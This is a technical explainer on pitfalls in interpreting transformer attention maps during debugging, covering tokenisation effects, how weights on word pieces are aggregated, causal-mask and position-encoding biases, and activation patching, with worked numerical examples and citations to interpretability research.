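# Pitfalls in reading attention maps when debugging transformer models

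## What an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of positions, and at many points in the computation each position takes in information from others. The map shows the proportions in which it does so. Each row corresponds to a position receiving information (the query position), each column to a position it can receive information from (the key position), and each cell holds an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1. The model computes these weights anyway, so developers can get them with little extra work. In a heat map, the weights look a lot like a record of what the model used to produce its answer, and developers often read them that way when debugging a failure.

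### From text to the residual stream

A program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many tokenisers also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text, which takes up a row and a column in every map like any other token. Chat models add more tokens. For example, the prompt that van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Do LLMs Cite?* has a BOS token, markers around the word "system" and two lines of dates before the first word of the instruction.

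An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the first hidden state at that position. A stack of layers transforms it, and in the Llama design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in full, each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

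$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $F$ is the block and $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector to a standard length. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final projection turns the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses these logits to pick the next token.

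Each column of the map is labeled with the input token at that position. Because each layer adds to the vector there, by layer 20 the vector at the position of "Uganda" may hold a good deal of information from elsewhere in the prompt.

Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices and produces its own map. One prompt therefore yields 144 maps in GPT-2 (12 layers of 12 heads), 512 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (16 layers of 32 heads) and 672 in LLaMA-3.2-3B (28 layers of 24 heads). These totals are based on the layer and head counts in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026).

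### One head, step by step

A head takes the rescaled hidden state at every position and multiplies it by three learned matrices. This gives each position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Loosely, the query stands for what a position is searching for, the key for what a position offers to such a search, and the value for what the head will pass on. (These are glosses. Nothing in training obliges the vectors to have such tidy meanings.)

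The head then compares the query at each position with the key at every position by taking their dot product. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so vectors pointing the same way get a high score. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector, because dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries.

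Next comes the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The mask adds 0 to the scores that the rule allows and minus infinity to the others. Finally the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0, and every row sums to 1. For all positions at once:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

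$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and $M$ is the mask. $A$ is the attention map. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their place in the sequence, which the formula leaves out.)

In this example, the text is "The cat sat" with a BOS token in front, and the query at "sat" gets the following invented scores after scaling.

| Key position | BOS | The | cat | sat |
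|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 7.39 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| Attention weight | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The bottom line is one row of the map. Its weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If the score of "cat" rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the weight on BOS drops from 0.58 to 0.42, although the score of BOS hasn't changed. Each weight therefore depends on every score in the row, not just the score for one pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports this problem with its own method, which breaks down the scores before the softmax. Explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

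The map is now complete, but the head is not finished. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so the output at "sat" is

$$0.58\,v_{\text{BOS}} + 0.08\,v_{\text{The}} + 0.21\,v_{\text{cat}} + 0.13\,v_{\text{sat}}$$

Another learned matrix, the output projection, converts the outputs of all heads in the block back to the size of the residual stream. This step is usually described as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by the matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding each result to the residual stream independently.

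*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides an attention head's computation into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it transmits. An attention map shows only where the head attends.

### How developers draw and use the map

An attention map is usually drawn as a heat map, with query positions down the side, key positions along the top and brighter cells for larger weights. With a causal mask, the upper right triangle is always empty and the top left cell is always 1, because the first position can attend only to itself. Each new token adds a row during generation. The last row tends to matter most for debugging, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

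A model produces too many attention weights to inspect individually. For a 100-token prompt, each map has 5,050 cells on or below the diagonal, so LLaMA-3.2-1B's 512 maps contain about 2.6 million weights. Developers therefore average over heads or layers, add up the weight on a span of text, or pick a head that looks interesting. Averaging can hide a head that attends strongly to a passage. If one head out of 32 puts 0.9 of its weight there and the rest put none, the average is below 0.03. Heads differed in a similar way in *AttnComp* (2025), a study of how to shorten retrieved text before a model answers from it. Those in the middle layers picked out the text relevant to a question, while those in lower and upper layers tended to focus on it less.

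In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) reviewed the literature on attention as explanation. They found that the intended user is typically a model developer, though this is often left unstated, and that the goal is to find the input tokens that mattered most for a prediction. They recommend other methods for that goal. Developers still turn to attention maps, often in response to one of two kinds of complaint.

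A developer looking at the attention map of a single failure could blame too little attention to an instruction or too much, and the map would not rule out either explanation. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines why models that reason before answering sometimes follow instructions worse. It measures the attention weight on the tokens that state the constraint, and finds that in cases where reasoning hurt, this weight was generally lower while the model wrote its answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares successful and failed generations on mathematics tasks across seven models, and finds that the failed ones put more attention on the constraint, with a gap that widened towards the end. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks and the measures differ.

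*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) shows how an explanation based on an attention map can go wrong. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer word, along with an instruction not to use that word. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so the pattern doesn't show that naming the word drew the model towards it. The study is a single-author preprint on one model, but its check is simple and only requires collecting maps from successes as well as failures.

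The other complaint is that the model took a fact from the wrong passage, or from no passage at all. The developer has a prompt with several retrieved documents and wants to know which one the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the document to produce the claim. If a model recalls a fact from training and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A bright patch over the document on the attention map looks like evidence of faithfulness. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) note in *RIFT* that developers routinely use attention-based tools in this way, and that few researchers have compared the results with causal effects in decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right.

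### Three questions behind one bright cell

A bright cell in an attention map shows where a head attended, but not what information it moved or whether that information changed the output. Much of the trouble in reading these maps comes from treating the cell as evidence of all three.

An attention map shows where a head attends, but not why it attends there. Kamath and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends at a second "Aunt". The model supplied "Sally", and their earlier analysis traced this to the "Sally" token in the first sentence. They call this unhelpful as an explanation, since it leaves open why the model attended to that token and not to another. When they analyzed the attention scores, they found some heads that respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which the attention weights don't show.

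The information a head moves depends on the value vectors. In the example above, suppose $v_{\text{BOS}}$ has length 0.1 and $v_{\text{cat}}$ has length 2. BOS then contributes a vector of length 0.058 and "cat" contributes one of length 0.42, about seven times as long, although BOS is by far the brightest cell in the row. Elhage and colleagues report that heads use certain tokens as a resting position when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vectors there are small. Even a long value vector from the position of "cat" may carry no information about cats, since the head computes it from a hidden state that may already include information from other tokens.

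Whether any of this changed the output depends on the rest of the network. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a transformer for a number-theory problem that takes a numbered sequence of coefficients as input. In one of the paper's models, positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Position 31 had the largest causal effect on the output, even though its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head that the paper tabulates. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, and position 11 was not among the top ten. The map correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter, but it was a poor guide to which ones.

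*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, may show the opposite case, in which text gets plenty of attention but has little effect. After a failure, the researchers added a correction to the instruction. Some models gave the correction about as much attention as the original task, but none of these models clearly did better with the correction than with an inverted version of it. The paper notes that attention alone cannot establish how language influences the robot's actions. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how far attention weight differs from causal influence in general.

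### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component affected the output, one has to change the component and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises the component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average value. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and replaces an internal value in one run with the value from the other. Zhang and colleagues treat such interventions as the gold standard for locating the cause of a behaviour, and treat large magnitudes, including large attention weights, as a quick first screen.

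Van Dort and Heuss patched between a run with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and a run with an irrelevant one. Their measure was the logit of the bracket that opens a citation minus the logit of the full stop, rescaled as follows:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The "clean" run had the relevant document and the "corrupted" run had the irrelevant one. When a value was copied from the clean run into the corrupted one, a score of 0 meant the patch did nothing and a score of 1 meant it fully restored the preference for citing. The results depended heavily on the direction of the patch. Corrupting one particular head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%.

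### Where misleading patterns enter

Every step from the text to the output can add something misleading to the map or leave out something important. The tokeniser determines how many columns a word occupies and adds columns for markers the user didn't type. Position affects the scores, and the causal mask gives early tokens more rows in which to receive weight. The softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1 even when nothing is relevant to the head, and much of that weight can go to an attention sink, a position (often the BOS token) that receives a large weight whatever its content. The value vectors then enlarge or shrink each contribution, which the map doesn't show. Later layers can cancel a head's output or compensate for its absence. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to change the "Sally" answer, and they suspect that when one head stops attending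 to a token, another in a later layer starts.

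## How tokenisation changes the map

Each row and column of an attention map stands for a token. If a word is split into several tokens, finding how much attention it received requires combining their values, and the result can depend on the method used to combine them.

### What gets a column

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, call byte-pair encoding the most widely used way of building a tokeniser. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. The splits depend on frequency, so they may not fall between the meaningful parts of a word. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, show how several tokenisers split "anticlinal". BERT's produces "anti", "clin" and "al", GPT-2's produces "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama 2's produces "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal". GPT-2's attention map therefore has no separate column for the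 prefix "anti" that a developer could use to check whether the model attended to it.

Splitting a word oddly doesn't necessarily hurt the model. Truong and colleagues tested 2,089 words with negative prefixes or suffixes, and even the best tokeniser kept the prefix or suffix as a separate token in at most 75% of cases. They found no significant correlation between a clean split and the models' ability to recognise the negation.

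Small edits can change how a tokeniser splits a word. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, "development" is a single token, but without its "p" it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". Many tokenisers also treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so GPT-2 has one token for "Liber" and another for "Liber" with a space in front. Some tokenisers give every digit its own token and others group digits together, so "2026" takes four columns in one model's map and fewer in another's. Kaplan and colleagues also cite findings that texts in other languages can need up to 13 times as many tokens as equivalent English texts.

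The markers that a chat template puts around the user's text compete in the softmax like any other tokens. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with readers' eye movements, leaves special tokens out and rescales the remaining values to shares of the sentence. This makes sense for a comparison with people, who never see the markers, but it changes the numbers. In the invented "The cat sat" row from the previous section, leaving out BOS and rescaling lifts "cat" from 0.21 to 0.50. (A template can also omit the BOS token or add a second one, which affects attention sinks.)

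When a developer runs prompts of different lengths as one batch, the software pads the shorter ones with a filler token, and a second mask stops the real tokens from attending to it. Without that mask, the filler receives attention weight. Even with the mask, the filler keeps its rows and columns in the stored table, and the meaningless numbers in its rows enter any average over all rows. Text-generation software usually puts the filler on the left, so the first word of a short prompt might be in column 9. Labels taken from the original prompt then end up on the wrong cells.

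### Combining the pieces of a word

Suppose one row of a map gives a weight of 0.20 to a single-token word and 0.08 to each of the four pieces of another word. To compare the two words, the developer has to reduce the four weights to one number.

| Rule | One-token word | Four-piece word | Word ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.32 | Four-piece word |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.08 | One-token word |
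| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.08 | One-token word |

The same row therefore supports opposite conclusions about which word the head attended to more.

The sum favours words with many pieces even when the head has no preference at all. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, each token gets $1/n$, and a word with $k$ pieces gets a sum of

$$k \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

If attention is spread evenly over 20 tokens, summing the weights within each word gives a one-token word a score of 0.05 and a rarer word split into four tokens a score of 0.20. The rarer word seems to matter four times as much only because the tokeniser split it. Taking the mean or maximum instead gives both words 0.05. This affects debugging because developers often care about names, technical terms or code identifiers, which tend to be split into several tokens.

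Summing the weights on a word's pieces correctly gives the share of the row's attention that went to the whole word. The mean corrects for the number of pieces, but it can hide the fact that one piece holds all the weight. For example, weights of 0, 0, 0 and 0.32 have the same mean as four weights of 0.08. The maximum would show the difference, but when weights vary from token to token, it also tends to favour longer words, because more pieces give more chances to include a large value.

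Published studies use all three rules. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether individual heads in BERT pick out grammatical relations between words. They summed the weights over the pieces of the word that received attention and averaged them over the pieces of the word that gave it. Averaging keeps the total attention from each word at 1. Only about 8% of the words in their data had more than one piece, so the rule affected a small part of the results. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) still uses this rule to compare models' attention with readers' eye movements and brain scans.

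*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) comes close to the mean rule by averaging the attention weights on the tokens that a programmer's gaze rested on. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) gives each word the highest score among its tokens, because the human reference annotations mark whole words. The paper does this for several BERT explanation methods, including raw attention weights.

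*Follow-up Attention* (2022), a comparison of programmers and code models, instead divides each token's weight equally among its characters. If the one-token word above had four letters, each would get 0.05. If the four-piece word had twelve, its letters would average about 0.027, so this method also ranks the four-piece word second.

A sum is easier to interpret when the values are designed to add up to an effect on the output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) sums SHAP values over the pieces of each word. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input tokens, so the sum for a word is its part of that difference. Summed attention weights give only the word's share of the attention in one row.

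### How the model joins the pieces

When a tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the model has to work out what the pieces mean together. Early layers combine them into one representation, usually at the last piece, in a process known as detokenisation. On the map, this can appear as attention from the last piece to the earlier ones.

Kaplan and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and recorded the average attention weight from the second piece to the first in each layer. As a control, they recorded how much one-token words attended to the token before them. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), second pieces attended more to the first piece than one-token words did to the preceding token. From layer 3 to layer 17 they attended less, and the weight fell by up to about 90% from its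 early peak. Words with three or four pieces behaved similarly. Attention to the earlier piece was higher again in layers 18, 21, 25, 27, 29 and 30, but Kaplan and colleagues see no coherent pattern in these later layers.

A bright cell between two pieces of a word in layer 2 is normal and isn't evidence that the word mattered for the answer. A dark cell in layer 12 also doesn't show that the model didn't use the first piece, because it may have already used it in layer 2.

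In GPT-2, the cell just left of the diagonal can be bright because of word-joining, a preference for nearby tokens, or both. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, separated the two effects using only the model's weights. They split the first layer's attention scores into terms that depend on the tokens and terms that depend on their positions. In the token terms, one head's best match for "iens" was "sap", as in "sapiens", and its best match for "Jackson" was "Peter". The position terms favoured nearby tokens, whatever they were.

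### What passes between the pieces

These measurements show where the pieces attend, but not what the last piece receives. Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated that with activation patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally treats as a single token and forced them into two pieces, so that they could compare the result with the model's hidden state for the unsplit word. Their score is the cosine similarity between the layer 30 hidden states at the last piece and at the unsplit word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it is 1 if the directions are identical.

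Some splits work much better than others. "Poor" as "po" and "or" scores 0.91, while "error" as "err" and "or" scores 0.48. Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared one piece. "Po|or" and "err|or" share the last piece, so the model starts with the same embedding there in both runs. Any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention.

For 6,409 such pairs, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how far this moved the failed run towards the other word, for example from "err|or" towards "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than any other single component. Patches before layer 1 had no effect.

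The patch changed the model's predictions too. The most likely next token matched the one for the unsplit word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5% without the patch. A patch from an unrelated word reached only 3.9%.

Layer 1 also carries information between neighbouring words, but the effect is about eight times larger within a word. As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Two separate words have no unsplit form, so for this comparison they measured similarity to the layer-30 state of the run that supplied the patch. By that measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words.

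Another 6,254 pairs shared the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, the attention output at the last piece was nearly the same in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward block in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention carries a signal about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece to form the word. An attention map doesn't show the feed-forward step.

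Patching three heads in layer 1 together closed 39% of the gap in the pairs that share a last piece. Almost all of the effect came through the value vectors at the first piece, while patching the queries, the keys or the attention pattern made a negligible difference. An attention map can therefore show much the same weights between the pieces in two runs, even though the model assembles "poor" in one and fails to assemble "error" in the other.

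Swapping the patterns changes little, probably because the head attends to the first piece in both runs. The small change doesn't mean that the head could do without attending to that piece, since a value vector with a weight of zero contributes nothing.

The main limitation is that the splits are artificial. Busigin and Pinter needed an unsplit version of every word, so they excluded the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenisers actually split. Kaplan and colleagues studied naturally split words, but their attention measurements are correlational. Within this scope, the result holds up well, as Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families.

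Models that represent position by rotating queries and keys, such as Llama 2, completed most of the process within 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a vector for each position, such as the larger GPT-2 models, took 5 to 10. A bright cell between word pieces in layer 6 is therefore less surprising in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 2.

When a word is split into five pieces, some information from the first piece reaches the last one through the pieces in between. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces together, the similarity score fell by up to 21%. The direct attention weight from the last piece to the first can therefore understate how much the first piece contributed.

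### Why the last piece often stands for the word

The model builds its representation of a whole word at the word's last piece, because the causal mask hides later pieces from earlier ones. When it processes "un", it has no access to "h" or "appiness", and the text could just as well continue with "fair".

Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish real words from scrambled ones using Llama 2's hidden states. Its accuracy reached 89% with the state at a word's last token, but only 61% with the state at the token before it. They also inserted the last token's hidden state into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete multi-token word in 64% of cases. It failed to reproduce about 23% of the words with a state from any layer, so the last token is a sensible default but not a reliable rule.

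A later token that uses "unhappiness" may therefore attend to "appiness" and hardly at all to "un". The sum and the maximum preserve that weight, but the mean divides it by three. A developer who checks only the column for "un" could conclude that the later token does not attend to the word. Using the first piece is more reasonable with BERT, which has no causal mask, so the first piece can attend to the others. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) represents each split word by the vector at its first piece.

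Splitting a word into tokens also affects the rows of an attention map. Clark and colleagues average the rows for the pieces of the attending word, which suits BERT because each piece can attend to the whole word. In a causal model, the row for "un" in "unhappiness" is computed without the rest of the word. The row for the last piece, "appiness", shows where the model attends once the whole word is available.

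### Why two maps may not line up

To find out why one prompt fails and another works, a developer might subtract one attention map from the other. This works only if both prompts have the same number of tokens and the unchanged words are in the same positions. If the developer replaces a one-token word with a four-token word, every later token moves three columns to the right and three rows down, so subtracting cell by cell compares unrelated pairs of tokens. Correcting a typo can have the same effect, as the "development" example shows.

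Matching the cells by word solves only part of the problem, because the softmax divides the same total among more tokens. If attention in the last row is uniform, each token gets 0.10 in the ten-token prompt and 0.077 in the thirteen-token one. Every unchanged word seems to lose 23% of its attention, although its score before the softmax is the same.

The ratio between two weights in a row avoids this dilution. For a query $i$ and keys $j$ and $k$ with scores $s_{ij}$ and $s_{ik}$, the softmax gives

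$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

The row total cancels out, so adding tokens elsewhere doesn't change the ratio as long as the two scores stay the same. But the extra tokens can change those scores by altering the hidden states and the distances between words. Comparing prompts of equal length is safer. Busigin and Pinter's pairs allow this because both words in a pair always have the same number of pieces.

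### Checks

Before interpreting an attention map, it is best to print the tokens the model received, after the chat template and padding are applied, and use them as the labels. The number of tokens should equal the number of rows. The list also shows which words are split into several tokens, and for those words it is worth combining the token scores in at least two ways. If the ranking of words changes with the method, the map doesn't establish which word received more attention.

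When comparing prompts, it helps to choose replacement words with the same number of tokens, as counted by the model's own tokeniser. If there are many examples, the analysis can also be repeated on those without split words. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) did this with Java code. It compared samples in which every word was a single token with samples that contained split words, whose pieces it recombined, and found similar results. If the results had differed, the split words would have been the first thing to investigate.

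To check an important word, one can change how it is split into tokens while keeping the text the same. This requires passing the token IDs directly to the model, since the tokeniser would produce the usual split again. If the word's attention score changes substantially while the model's predictions stay about the same, the score partly reflects the tokenisation.

Some ways of splitting a word disrupt the model's predictions, so the predictions have to be checked before the attention maps. Busigin and Pinter compared different splits of the same word, and the following examples come from the words with the largest gaps between their best and worst splits. The KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities are from those for the unsplit word, with 0 meaning no difference.

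| Word and its most likely next token | Split | KL divergence | Most likely next token after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown: "in" | sh + own | 0.06 | "in" |
| | show + n | 4.51 | "ights" |
| cried: "out" | c + ried | 0.27 | "out" |
| | cr + ied | 4.26 | "ie" |
| median: "household" | med + ian | 0.31 | "et" |
| | media + n | 5.85 | "ation" |

When "shown" is split into "show" and "n", the model seems to process the "n" as the start of "nights". A map from that run can't show how tokenisation affects attention to "shown", because the model is no longer processing that word. Splitting it into "sh" and "own" is a better test, because this hardly changes the model's predictions.

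## How position changes the map

A token's position in the prompt affects how much attention weight it receives, whatever the token is. This is partly because a causal mask lets early tokens receive weight in more rows of the map than late ones. The rest of the effect comes from the model's position encoding, depth and training data. Rescaling the map can correct for the mask, but working out how much of a bright cell's weight is due to the other positional effects takes more than one prompt.

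### What the causal mask does to column totals

Developers who want one importance score per token often add up the columns of the map. These totals are uneven even for a head with no preferences. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions that the causal mask allows. Row $i$ has $i$ of them, so each gets a weight of $1/i$. With $n$ tokens, the total for column $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

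For a ten-token prompt, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Token 1 | Token 5 | Token 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 2.93 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Total divided by the number of rows that can attend to the token | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The same, with each weight first multiplied by its row number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The column totals make token 1 look 29 times as important as token 10, although the head treats every token alike. Dividing each total by the number of eligible rows (ten for token 1, six for token 5, one for token 10) still leaves token 1's average almost three times token 10's, because early rows have fewer tokens to share the weight and all of row 1's weight must go to token 1. Multiplying each weight by its row number turns it into a multiple of the even share, so every weight in this head becomes 1.

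Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AccKV*, apply both corrections at once to models that process audio and video. With positions counted from 1, they replace each weight by

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{i}{n-j+1}\,A_{ij}$$

They also point out that the last token's total can never exceed the first token's, because the first token gets a weight of 1 from row 1 alone, while the last token receives weight from only one row. *Evict3R* (2025), a paper on models that reconstruct scenes from a stream of images, likewise argues for correcting for both row length and the number of chances a token has had to receive attention.

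The correction works only if evenly spread attention is the right baseline for the head. If a head always puts all its weight on the previous token (and, in row 1, on token 1 itself), then in a ten-token prompt the corrected score is 5.0 for token 9 and 0.3 for token 1. The end of the prompt now looks important, even though the head ignores content.

Reading a single row avoids the problem. In the last row, a single softmax covers all $n$ tokens, so even attention would give each token $1/n$. But the model can still give some positions more weight within that row.

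### How position encodings change the scores

A position encoding gives the model information about word order. GPT-2 uses a learned absolute encoding, which adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. Queries and keys therefore contain information about position as well as content, so a head can learn to favour a particular position or distance.

ALiBi, an encoding used in the BLOOM and MPT models, subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with distance:

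$$s_{ij} - m\,(i-j)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the content score and $m$ is a fixed slope. If $m$ is 0.1 and two keys have equal content scores, a key 1 token back gets about 7.4 times ($e^{2}$) the weight of a key 21 tokens back.

Llama and many other models use a rotary encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product, only the difference between the two angles remains, so the score depends on the content and the distance between the tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The slowest typically turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of distance lower the score by only about 0.5% for a query and key that were aligned before rotation.

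Fast pairs can pick out an exact distance. If a pair turns by one radian per token and the learned matrices align the query with a key one token back, the score is highest for the previous token and drops to 54% of that value one step to either side. With a single pair, the score would be almost as high for a token seven places back, but several pairs with different speeds can single out the previous token. A head that puts most of its weight on that token is called a previous-token head.

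A head that follows position can look as if it responds to meaning when you test only one prompt. In "The drug is not safe", the row for "safe" has a bright cell at "not", so a developer might conclude that the head tracks negation. If the developer changes the text to "not entirely safe" and the bright cell moves to "entirely", the head was following position.

A head that favours recent tokens appears to have found the relevant document when that document comes last before the question, but highlights the wrong one when the relevant document comes first. Averaging the head's weights at each distance over many unrelated texts shows this preference.

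### How the bias builds up over layers

From the second layer on, each position already holds information from earlier ones, so a query that attends to position 2 also takes in some information from token 1. Wu and colleagues treat the causal mask as a network of paths for information. Information from token 1 can reach a later position directly or through any of the tokens in between, while information from a token near the end has few paths.

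Multiplying the attention maps of successive layers sums the contributions of all these paths. With three tokens and attention spread evenly in every layer, the last position draws on the input as follows.

| Number of layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The last row of each separate map is even, so the maps don't show this drift. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for the same case for long sequences. With two layers, a token at relative position $x$ (0 for the start, 1 for the end) has $\ln(1/x)$ times the even share of influence. That is 4.6 times the even share for a token 1% of the way in, and 0.69 times for one in the middle.

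Wu and colleagues prove that the drift also occurs when attention is uneven. As long as the learned matrices stay within bounds, token 1's share approaches 1 as layers are added, because the softmax gives every allowed position a nonzero weight. A sliding window, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

Distance decay works in the other direction. In a single layer with an ALiBi-style penalty, the weight falls steadily with distance. Over $t$ layers, Wu and colleagues find that combined influence peaks at a distance of about

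$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With 30 layers, the peak is about 285 tokens back at a slope of 0.1 and 46 tokens back at a slope of 0.5. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

To test the theory, the researchers trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label. The network then received one more item and had to output the label of the matching item in the sequence. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. In the tests, the same item appeared in two positions but had the correct label in only one, and the researchers compared accuracy when they swapped the correct position. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more, whichever encoding they used. RoPE reduced this preference, and ALiBi-style decay reduced it much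 more.

In a second experiment, the correct item was always first or last during training. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the network learned to prefer the first position but not the last. With RoPE or a fixed absolute encoding, it learned both preferences and did worst when the correct item was in the middle. That pattern didn't appear when the training data favoured other positions or none.

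Real models don't collapse onto the first token as the theory predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to the residual stream, which carries each position's own information forward unchanged. They replace each layer's map $A$ with

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda A$$

where $I$ keeps every position as it is and $\lambda$ is the strength of the attention block, measured from the size of its output relative to the residual stream. In the three-token example, two layers with $\lambda = 0.2$ give shares of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.75, so the last token now dominates.

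They measured the influence of each position in ten models by taking the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input token, then compared the results with this calculation. They defined the difference between the calculated and measured profiles as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this difference averaged 0.62 when they ignored the residual stream and 0.09 when they measured $\lambda$ for each layer.

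This matters for attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace an output back to the input. The common version weights attention and the residual stream equally in every layer, and its average distance was 0.60, hardly better than ignoring the residual stream. A rollout that highlights the start of the prompt may reflect little more than the causal mask.

For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content scores and kept only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured $\lambda$. The resulting profile came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured one, which was often U-shaped, with more influence at the two ends than in the middle. Position alone can therefore account for much of a model's average profile, but not for how influence differs between prompts, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

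### When position passes for importance

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache grows with the text, and compression methods save memory by deleting entries that seem unimportant. H2O, a popular method, keeps the tokens with the highest column totals and the most recent tokens.

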